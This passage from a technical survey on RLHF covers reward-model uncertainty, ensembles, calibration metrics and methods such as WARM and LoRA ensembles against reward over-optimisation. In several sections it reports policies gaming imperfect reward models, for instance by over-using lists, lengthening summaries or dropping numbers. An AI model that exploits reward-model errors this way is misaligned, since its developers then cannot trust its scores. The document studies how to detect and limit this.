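ε + β KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

Making the second term small requires a small β, but the required n grows exponentially in 1/β. Even ignoring the other factors, a million comparisons are enough only if e^(2/β) is below a million, which means β must be above 0.145. The failure that Huang and colleagues construct occurs at β below 0.036 for the same n. The two papers therefore don't conflict, and both suggest that with a KL penalty alone, β can safely shrink only about as fast as 1/log n.

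The right score depends on why the developer adds the penalty. If a developer wants the policy to stay near the reference for its own sake, perhaps to keep its answers varied, the result of Wu and colleagues applies directly. But developers often add the penalty because they don't trust r̂ far from the data, and then the true reward matters. The simulations by Wu and colleagues don't settle the question for language models, because they used six possible answers, simple linear rewards and β = 1, and collected new comparisons during training instead of using a fixed dataset. In that setting, the plain estimate did almost as well as more elaborate methods.

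### Assumptions that large models break

All these guarantees assume that the model can represent the truth. Zhu, Liu and Wu and their colleagues assume that the true reward is one of the candidate rewards, and χPO assumes that the best penalised policy is one of the candidate policies. If the true reward isn't a candidate, it lies outside the confidence set and pessimism may offer no protection. In the earlier example of a reward model linear in length, enough comparisons of short answers would bring even the lowest plausible reward of a 600-word answer close to 7, although its true reward is 0.

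People's choices may not fit any single reward function, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal can then be a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering such a policy are not enough to find one. In their construction, the data cover the policy with a coefficient of at most 2, and only two preference patterns are possible. Every method still falls short by at least 1/8 on one of the two patterns, however large n is.

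The bounds also grow exponentially with the range of rewards, R. An R of 5 means that people prefer the best answer to the worst 99.3% of the time, which is not an extreme preference. The factor (1 + e^R)² in the bound of Liu and colleagues is then about 22,000. Even if C and ι both equal 1, it takes about 30 million comparisons to bring the bound on the loss below 5, the whole range of the reward. The size of the model also loosens the bound. If we count every setting of a billion 16-bit weights as a separate policy, log |Π| is about 11 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any preference dataset. Many of those settings produce nearly identical policies, so the effective number must be smaller, but the theorem doesn't provide it.

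For rewards that are not linear in their parameters, Zhu and colleagues could prove only a bound with an extra curvature term that doesn't vanish as n grows. They leave open how to remove it. Even in the linear case, the width f contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can calculate the penalty from the theorem alone. If the width is too small, the policy can still exploit errors in r̂, and if it is too large, the policy hardly improves on the baseline. The same problem applies to the weight α in RPO and β in χPO. A developer has to try different values and judge the resulting policies, or find some other estimate of how wrong each score could be.

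## How is a reward model's uncertainty measured in practice?

The most direct way to estimate how wrong a score could be is to train several reward models, say K of them, for the same task and measure how much their scores differ. The average of the K scores is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation is the measure of its uncertainty. What the standard deviation captures depends on how the models differ.

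The models in the simplest ensemble differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the comparisons. The spread then reflects randomness in training, as it does for the ten Gemma-based models in the second section. Training each model on a resampled dataset also captures the uncertainty that comes from limited data. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an ensemble in which every comparison randomly received a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each model, so each model learned from about half the data. For a linear reward model with plenty of comparisons, the spread from this procedure approximates the standard error.

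Gleave and Irving's models all started from the same pretrained language model, so they had much the same features. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues instead pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same held-out accuracy. But two models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant.

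Each model's zero point is arbitrary, so the spread of raw scores across models can be misleading. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on (r̂(x, y⁺) + r̂(x, y⁻))², which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Banerjee and Gopalan instead measure the spread of reward differences. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that reads both answers at once and predicts the difference between their rewards, rather than scoring each answer separately.

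A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of its own spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical relative error of 71% for a variance estimated from five models, using the formula √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of models. The same formula gives 47% for ten models, and reducing the error to 10% would take about 200. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that adding models cannot reveal an error they all share, which a later section discusses.

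### Cheaper ensembles

The members of a reward model ensemble can share most of their weights. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that ten separate copies of their 2-billion-parameter reward model would take up about 90 GB of storage. Ten output layers on one shared copy took up 9.34 GB and produced all ten scores in one pass through the network. Because every member uses the same features, this kind of ensemble does not measure uncertainty about those features.

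Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives the members of an ensemble somewhat different features while using only a modest amount of memory. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one, separately for every member. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. The ensemble still takes a lot of computation because every member must score every answer, as Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) note in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.

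Dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off a random subset of the model's internal features, and K different subsets give K scores. The fraction the developer chooses to switch off directly affects the spread of the scores, so the spread needs checking against data before anyone treats it as a measure of uncertainty.

### One model with a distribution over its weights

The Laplace approximation calculates the uncertainty of a single model from the curvature of its likelihood. For a linear last layer, it takes the fitted weights η̂ and treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around them with covariance H⁻¹, where

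H = λI + Σᵢ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) Δφᵢ Δφᵢᵀ.

The sum is the information matrix J from the second section. The new term, λI, comes from the assumption, made before seeing any data, that each weight is normal with mean zero and variance 1/λ. This term makes H invertible even when J is not. The variance of an answer's score is φᵀH⁻¹φ, and the variance of the difference between two scores is vᵀH⁻¹v, where v is the difference in features.

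Suppose the last layer has two features, which measure how completely an answer covers the question and how much of the answer is in tables. In 400 comparisons the two answers differ by 1 in completeness alone, and in five they differ by 1 in tables alone. Both fitted weights are 1, so each comparison contributes about 0.2 units of information. With λ = 1, H is diagonal, with entries 400 × 0.2 + 1 = 81 for completeness and 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 2 for tables.

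| Answer | Features | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.22 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.41 |
| C | (1, 2) | 3 | 1.42 |

A and B have the same score, but B's score is more than six times as uncertain because it depends entirely on the weight for tables, which only five comparisons test. The scores of B and C are both very uncertain, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.11 because an error in that weight changes both scores equally.

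The prior matters most where there is the least data. Lowering λ to 0.01 leaves A's standard deviation at 0.22 but raises B's to 1.99. If no comparison had tested tables, B's standard deviation would be 2 with the original prior and 20 with the weaker one. The method correctly identifies B as the uncertain answer, but for untested features the size of the uncertainty depends on the developer's choice of prior.

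This method adds little computation to scoring an answer. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries. The developer inverts it once, and each answer then takes about 17 million extra multiplications, which is small compared with a pass through a network with billions of weights.

Researchers differ over what goes into the matrix. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses feature differences, as above. Zhang and colleagues sum φφᵀ over individual answers. If both answers in every pair used tables equally, their formula would assign low uncertainty to the weight for tables, although the comparisons would contain no information about it. The theorem behind their formula also assumes an infinitely wide network and includes a constant error term that the formula omits.

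Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extend the approximation beyond the last layer. They train a reward model with a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way, then calculate the curvature of the likelihood with respect to the adapter's weights. Treating the score as linear in those weights near their fitted values gives the variance

gᵀΣg,

where Σ is the inverse of the curvature matrix, including the prior, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter's weights. The gradient takes the place of φ, so the variance includes uncertainty about features that the adapter can change. In their best-of-N experiments, the deduction for uncertainty grew at high KL divergence, which suggests that heavier selection favoured less certain answers.

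This section covers how to measure uncertainty about a reward that is assumed to be a fixed number. Some reward models instead output a distribution of rewards, which can also represent disagreement among raters. A later section covers those models.

### Evenly matched or unknown?

A reward model's own probabilities are not a reliable measure of its uncertainty, because 50% can mean either that there is too little data to estimate which answer is better or that people are evenly divided. If 1,000 people compare two answers and split 500 to 500, the estimated gap is 0 with a standard error of only 0.06. The gap between A and B in the example is also 0, but its standard deviation is 1.43.

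The law of total variance separates the two cases. Let Y be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise, and let p be its chance of winning. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)],

where the variance and the average on the right are taken over the plausible reward functions. The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. For both pairs the total is 0.25, but the epistemic part is about 0.00025 for the pair with 1,000 votes and 0.07 for A and B. A large gap can likewise be poorly known. C leads an answer with neither feature by 3, with a standard deviation of 1.42.

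Gleave and Irving found that labelling the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 50% worked no better than labelling pairs chosen at random. They suspect that many of the pairs near 50% were simply close calls.

### Calibration of predictions and intervals

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated probabilities with outcomes. One sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability and calculates

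ECE = Σₘ wₘ |fₘ − pₘ|,

where wₘ is the share of predictions in bin m, pₘ is their average stated probability and fₘ is how often the predicted preference occurred. A bin of predictions at 80% that come true 70% of the time contributes 0.1 times its share.

*RewardUQ* extends this to intervals. Each answer gets an interval r̂ ± c·u, where u is the estimated standard deviation and c is a chosen multiplier. The upper bound on the chance that y beats y′ then comes from the highest plausible score for y and the lowest for y′. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) counts only violations of the bound:

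EBCE = Σₘ wₘ max(fₘ − p̄ₘ, 0),

where p̄ₘ is the average upper bound in bin m. Lower bounds give the same total, because the evaluation includes every pair in both orders.

A model can score well on either measure without giving useful uncertainty estimates. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero. Intervals that run from 0% to 100% have an EBCE of zero. Intervals of zero width have an EBCE of half the ECE, so a model with accurate probabilities can do well on both measures without estimating any uncertainty. EBCE also compares averages within a bin, so it can't show how often individual intervals contain the true reward. Checking that requires known rewards, as in the simulations by Liu and colleagues in the second section.

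### Four methods side by side

Most studies had used one method without comparing it with others. RewardUQ trained four and tested them in the same way:

| Method | What it trains | Where the spread comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | Small neural networks on frozen features | 20 heads |
| Adapter ensemble | LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with a linear head | 8 adapters |
| Dropout | A DPO policy, whose implied reward gives the score | 20 random dropout patterns |
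| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on frozen features | Laplace variance |

The head ensemble's loss penalises each head for moving away from its random starting weights, which keeps the heads different from one another. It also includes Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty, which keeps the scores centred.

The researchers started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. They ran the adapter ensemble and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods required. They trained on preference pairs from UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) or Tulu 3 (273,000). They chose the settings using about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, requiring an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01,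 and ran the final tests on RewardBench.

To rank the methods, they call a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. With T correct and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

Model size and the starting model affected this score more than the choice of method did. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble, which depend on frozen features, gained most from starting with a Skywork reward model. When training started from a general Qwen model, the adapter ensemble and dropout did better, presumably because their training could adapt the features. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when the training data were UltraFeedback, so *RewardUQ* recommends neither outright. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

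Calibration differed less between methods. On RewardBench, *RewardUQ* reports ECE below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04 throughout. These bounds are two and four times the limits used to choose the settings, which suggests that calibration got somewhat worse on the new data. The head ensemble's EBCE rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, possibly because of overfitting. The smallest models' probabilities clustered around 50%, and their more extreme probabilities tended to be slightly too extreme.

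The ranking score mixes the quality of the uncertainty estimates with plain accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and is confident on half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. It scores 0.37. A model with the same accuracy and intervals of zero width is confident in every prediction and scores 0.40. Part of the advantage of starting from Skywork therefore comes from predicting preferences more accurately, although those models also made more confident correct predictions.

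The intervals are also hard to interpret as confidence intervals. They extend two standard deviations either side for the head ensemble and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. To save computation, the Bayesian head also omits the factors σ(1 − σ) from H. These factors are at most 0.25, so where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviations are at most half what the full formula gives. All the intervals also include errors that would cancel in the difference between two rewards, as Liu and colleagues' intervals did for PRISM. In the example, the intervals for B and C overlap when they extend two standard deviations either side, so the comparison would count as unconfident, though the estimated gap is nine standard deviations from zero.

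### Does disagreement track actual error?

Predictions can be well calibrated on average even if the uncertainty estimates are no higher for the least accurate ones. Gleave and Irving tested for this using an artificial labeller, a reward model fitted to a full dataset of human comparisons of summaries. They trained ensembles on labels sampled from its predicted probabilities. Because they knew the probability behind each label, they could calculate the true error of each prediction as its KL divergence from the labeller's. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities.

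The rank correlation between this variance and the actual error ranged from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. Larger models helped modestly, and resampling the data made no statistically significant difference. In separate tests on human labels, the ensembles' average probabilities were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later finding that models disagree more when their pretraining differs.

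Gleave and Irving point out that a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation in error. But no uncertainty estimate could explain all of it, because a very uncertain prediction can still be nearly right by luck. If errors were normal and we knew every standard deviation exactly, the rank correlation would be about 0.4 when the standard deviations vary by a typical factor of 1.5, and a little under 0.6 when they vary by a factor of 2. So 0.36 is weak, but it may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

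Xu and colleagues got more encouraging results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 pairs. They measured uncertainty with a variance much like the Laplace one, calculated from features of the whole pair. On RewardBench and a harder benchmark, RM-Bench, the model's accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose. The uncertainty was also higher on both benchmarks than on the source of the training data. When they sent the most uncertain 9% of RewardBench pairs to a stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 89.2%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it only to 87.5%. A better judge could therefore get many of the uncertain pairs right, so they were not all just close calls. These benchmarks cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, so the true uncertainty probably varies more between pairs than among summaries, which makes it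 easier to detect.

### Testing where the policy goes

All these tests use answers that nobody had optimised against the reward model, so, like held-out accuracy, they can miss errors that matter for optimised answers. In the two-feature example, only about five in 405 similar held-out comparisons would test the weight for tables, so the estimated uncertainty about that weight could be wrong by a factor of ten with hardly any effect on ECE or EBCE.

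In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested how changing English summaries affected an older reward model's accuracy and calibration. Translating the summaries into French, Spanish or German lowered accuracy from 72.3% to an average of 65.7% and raised ECE from 0.145 to 0.200. They also inserted, deleted and replaced random words. Calibration was worst when few words were changed, because accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence. When many words were changed, confidence fell to a suitable level. A policy moves away from its starting point gradually during training, so its answers are probably more like the lightly edited summaries, though random edits are still very different from edits that raise the score.

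Choosing the answer with the highest score makes its interval less reliable, even when none of the answers is unfamiliar. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors. Correct 95% intervals contain the true reward for 95 of the answers on average. The interval for the highest-scoring answer contains it only 8% of the time, because all 100 errors would have to be below 1.96 standard deviations. A Bayesian interval, like Smith and Winkler's correction, avoids this problem only if its prior is right.

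Some evidence suggests that uncertainty estimates at least rise as the policy changes during training. Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly sampled summaries from a policy during RLHF and compared how their reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. In a synthetic test with known rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that their last-layer estimate tracked the gap between r̂ and r and signalled over-optimisation. An uncalibrated estimate can still serve as a warning, but a method that subtracts the estimate from the reward also needs the estimate's size to be about right. None of these studies collected human comparisons of the optimised policy's answers to check that size.

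## Does training against several reward models prevent over-optimisation?

Training a policy against several reward models usually delays over-optimisation and produces a better policy, but it doesn't reliably prevent over-optimisation. Reward models trained with different random seeds overrate somewhat different answers, so an answer that exploits an error in one model may get ordinary scores from the others. The policy can still exploit any error that all the models share.

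The policy needs a single reward for each answer, so the developer has to combine the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules. For K models with scores r̂₁, …, r̂_K, the combined reward is

mean: r̄ = (1/K) Σᵢ r̂ᵢ

minimum: minᵢ r̂ᵢ

variance rule: r̄ − λ · (variance of the r̂ᵢ),

where λ sets the price of disagreement. Suppose five models give answer A the scores (2.2, 2.3, 2.1, 2.2, −0.8) and answer B the scores (1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5):

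| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Variance rule, λ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks A higher, while the other two rules rank B higher. The mean therefore picks a bad answer if the fifth model is right about A, and the conservative rules reject the better answer if the other four are right. (The variance here is calculated by dividing by K − 1. Coste and colleagues' formula divides by K, which would give A 0.9.)

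The conservative rules also depend on each model's zero point, which comparisons cannot determine. Adding 3 to both of the fifth model's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. But all five scores for A are then close to 2.2, while those for B range from 1.4 to 4.5, so the minimum and the variance rule switch to A. The mean prefers A by 0.1 both before and after the change. Anyone using a conservative rule therefore has to align the zero points, for example with the centring penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the loss.

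Coste and colleagues point out that the minimum of the models' scores overrates an answer only if every model does. This can still happen often in a large sample. If the five models' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would overrate one answer in 32 on average, or about 390 answers in a best-of-12,500 sample. The minimum also differs from the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analyse, because it can use a different model for each answer. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. The minimum is 0 for both answers, but a policy that gives each answer half the time has an average score of 1 under either model.

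### An adversary that joins the rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that all three rules come from one expression. They treat an answer's reward as a random quantity with distribution p, which could be the K scores with equal weight. An adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the reward low, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from p. The answer's effective reward is what remains:

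r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

This is the first section's policy problem with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice of Q is therefore proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), and, with the average taken over p, the effective reward is

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and r̃ is the mean. When β approaches zero, moving is free and r̃ becomes the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expression is exactly

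r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

For answer A at β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the score of −0.8 from 20% to 83%. This lowers the average reward from 1.6 to −0.30 and costs 0.93, so r̃ is 0.63. Other values of β give:

| β | A by the normal formula | A by the exact expression | B by the exact expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.51 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
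| 0.1 | −7.4 | −0.64 | 1.48 |

At β = 0.1 the normal formula gives A a value far below its lowest score. The exact expression can't go below the lowest score, because the adversary can only reweight the five scores. Putting all the weight on the lowest adds a penalty of β log 5, so the exact value lies between the lowest score and β log 5 above it. The normal formula goes lower because it assumes a long lower tail, which none of the five scores supports.

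The normal formula also treats high and low outliers alike. An answer that exploits an error in a single model might score (1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 4.0). These scores have the same mean and variance as A's, so the normal formula gives both answers 0.70 at β = 1, while the exact expression gives this answer 1.21.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate more than a mean and a rough variance. For simplicity, they set the adversary's β equal to the policy's KL penalty weight, but acknowledge that the two could differ. The example suggests that they should differ. KL penalties in RLHF are often 0.1 or less, which makes λ at least 5, and a single outlying score then outweighs everything else. Coste and colleagues got good results with λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, which correspond to β = 1 and β = 5.

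Without the adversary, nearly the same calculation adds a bonus for uncertainty. If we shift the rewards so that exp(r/β) never exceeds 1, we can interpret it as the probability that an answer counts as optimal. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of β log E[exp(r/β)], which is μ + σ²/(2β) if the reward is normally distributed. The exponential gets steeper as the reward rises, so a chance of a very high reward raises the average more than an equal chance of a very low one lowers it. At β = 0.1, the effective reward is 2.2 for A and 1.5 for B.

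The sign of the correction therefore depends on the assumptions and can't be determined from uncertainty alone. The usual RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over p replaces r with its mean. If the ensemble's mean were the true expected reward given the data, optimising it would be best on average. In practice the two differ, because maximum-likelihood scores lack the shrinkage towards a prior that Smith and Winkler's correction requires when data are thin. Penalising disagreement between the reward models is a rough substitute for that shrinkage.

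### Tests with a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on these pairs, usually with 44 million parameters each, and then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The proxies differed only in their random seeds. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

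The best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500. With clean labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all ended with gold scores about 30% above that of the average single proxy, and none over-optimised. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, and only the mean over-optimised. The gold score's zero point is set by convention, so percentage gains are hard to interpret, and the shapes of the curves are better evidence than the sizes of the gains.

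The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it throughout the 3,000 training steps without visibly reducing performance. With a single proxy and noisy labels, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, and the resulting policy was much worse.

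With noisy labels, the mean failed in this experiment because the policy moved towards answers on which the proxies disagreed. The variance between the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1.

A fourth proxy gave a noticeable improvement over three, but a fifth added little. One reason could be that the errors are correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives the variance of the mean's error as

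σ² [1/K + (1 − 1/K)ρ],

where σ² is now the variance of one model's error and ρ the average correlation between two models' errors. If ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2. If ρ were 0.2, five would be worth 2.8. Making the models less alike can therefore help more than adding to their number.

### Tests with human preferences

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are likely to make correlated errors. Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of shared pretraining using their T5 reward models for summaries. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with other seeds scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them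 at 2.35. The apparent gain over a random summary was therefore about a tenth smaller when the scoring model shared the same pretraining, and about a quarter smaller when it did not.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, whose members had either the same pretraining or different pretraining. They trained the reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of a chat assistant's replies, and used a still larger T5 model, trained on the same comparisons, as the judge. The table below uses the mean rule for the ensembles. Its best-of-N columns give the share of prompts on which the chosen answer beat one from the starting policy, and its reinforcement-learning (RL) columns give the judge's average reward at the best KL penalty tested.

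| Reward model | Summaries, best-of-64 | Chat, best-of-32 | Summaries, RL | Chat, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 770M | 79.2% | 75.9% | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Five, 770M, same pretraining | 81.4% | 77.6% | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| Five, 770M, different pretraining | 85.0% | 79.2% | 2.04 | 2.29 |
| One, 3B | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.73 | 2.32 |
| Five, 3B, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% | 2.36 | 2.56 |
| Five, 3B, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% | 2.37 | 2.65 |

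Ensembles of reward models beat single models of the same size throughout. The gain was larger when the members of an ensemble had been pretrained differently from each other, though hardly at all for 3-billion-parameter models in RL on summaries. The judge's reward still fell late in RL for many policies. This happened most often with single models and least often with ensembles of differently pretrained members, where it happened only with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters).

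The T5 judge probably missed some of the over-optimisation, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. A prompted PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on those comparisons, also preferred the policies trained against ensembles to those trained against single reward models, but it found more over-optimisation than the T5 judge.

Pessimism made little difference here. With 3-billion-parameter reward models that differed in pretraining, best-of-64 summaries won 90.0% of the time when chosen by the mean reward, 89.5% when chosen by the mean minus one standard deviation, and 88.3% when chosen by the minimum. The conservative rules slightly beat the mean only on summarisation with smaller reward models. Choosing from 64 answers applies much less optimisation than choosing from 12,500, which may explain why the mean did better than in the noisy experiment of Coste and colleagues.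 But the mean also did well in RL, which optimises more strongly. The results on human data therefore support averaging more than they support adding a penalty to the average.

### Errors that survive the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for writing habits that the policies had learned but that were rare in the comparison data. They trained some policies against a single 770-million-parameter reward model and others against the mean score of an ensemble of such models, each pretrained differently.

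After training against the ensemble, about half of the chat policy's answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied directly from the post. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but training amplified this difference.

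For a third task, the researchers trained reward models to detect whether a summary is consistent with a news article. Policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. The ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and varying the pretraining made little difference, probably because every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy.

None of the combining rules can correct errors that all the models share. If all five models give a list an extra 2 points, the mean and the minimum both rise by 2 and the variance doesn't change. The models learned a similar association from the same data and extended it in the same way to answers unlike any in the comparisons. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues draw a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, who used a single model to produce their artificial labels and used that model's score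 as their main measure.

### Ensembles of adapters

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory an ensemble needs, but they make its members more alike. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that five ordinary adapters gave poor uncertainty estimates. Disagreement among them rose quickly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, so it poorly distinguished good answers from those of policies that had over-optimised at 50 to 100 nats.

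To address this, the researchers add a term to the loss that encourages the adapters to differ. Each adapter contains a thin matrix that determines which directions of the network's internal features the adapter responds to. The researchers stack the five matrices into one. If the adapters are identical, the stack has no more independent rows than a single adapter's matrix. The added term therefore favours a large nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values), a tractable proxy for the number of independent rows. With this term, disagreement grew more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

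The policy was trained on the ensemble's mean reward minus a multiple of its standard deviation, together with a KL penalty. In summarisation experiments with four random seeds, policies trained on the mean alone over-optimised substantially, and the uncertainty penalty stopped this. Policies trained with the penalty ended with a lower estimated reward and a higher gold score than those trained on the mean alone. Training the adapters changed only 4.5% of the parameters of a 350-million-parameter reward model and 1.25% of those of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

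The chat results are weaker evidence because a 3-billion-parameter gold model scored policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Zhai and colleagues chose the gold model for its larger training set. They also warn that the penalty can keep the policy from giving good answers that are only slightly unusual.

Adapters seem to work better than the alternative that needs the least compute, which is to give one shared network several output layers, or linear heads. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

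### Averaging the weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network, then averages their weights into a single reward model. Scoring an answer therefore takes no more compute than with one of the original models.

Averaging the reward models' weights works because fine-tuning moves each model only a short way from a shared starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two arbitrary neural networks would normally produce a useless model. The models must still differ for averaging to help, so the researchers vary the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and the checkpoint from which each run starts.

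Averaging the reward models' weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their scores when the changes in the weights are small. The two methods differ more when labels are wrong. After the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

A simplified two-layer model suggests why. If each run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the reward models' scores makes the feature's contribution proportional to p. Averaging their network weights scales the feature by p in each layer, so its contribution is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts 81 times as much as one that 10% learn, compared with nine times as much when scores are averaged. Weight averaging therefore removes most of the quirks that a single run picked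 up from mislabelled pairs.

In RL on summaries, a policy trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The language model that had supplied the training labels also judged these comparisons. When measured with a separate, larger reward model, over-optimisation still occurred, but later. Averaging ten models delayed it further without raising the peak score. Ramé and colleagues had the resources to test score averaging with only two models, and weight averaging did better with that number.

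The method lacks two advantages of an ordinary ensemble. It produces a single score, so there is no disagreement to measure or penalise. It also requires all the reward models to start from the same pretrained network, which rules out the differently pretrained models that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Averaging also leaves a feature that every run learns (p = 1) at full weight, so if all the reward models score long summaries higher, their average will too, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge.

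### Several models or one larger one?

These experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and their reward models had at most 7 billion parameters. Later papers, such as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), still used the conservative rules as baselines. Later tests did not always use larger models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used reward models of only 70 and 160 million parameters to study what happens when the developer retrains the reward model between rounds of policy training, a question Coste and colleagues had left open.

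In that setting, the ways of combining reward models performed similarly, and the paper recommends choosing between them by how much compute they need. Larger reward models did better throughout, and the ensemble and the minimum gained most from the larger size. But by the fourth round, these methods were still only approaching the results of a baseline that pooled the comparison data.

The extra compute an ensemble needs depends on how the developer uses it. A forward pass through a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, and a training step takes roughly 6. PPO runs the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model that predicts the reward, and it trains the policy and the value model. If all four models are the same size, PPO takes about 20 operations per parameter per token, and four more reward models add 8, or 40%. In best-of-N, which only generates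 and scores responses, going from one reward model to five triples the compute.

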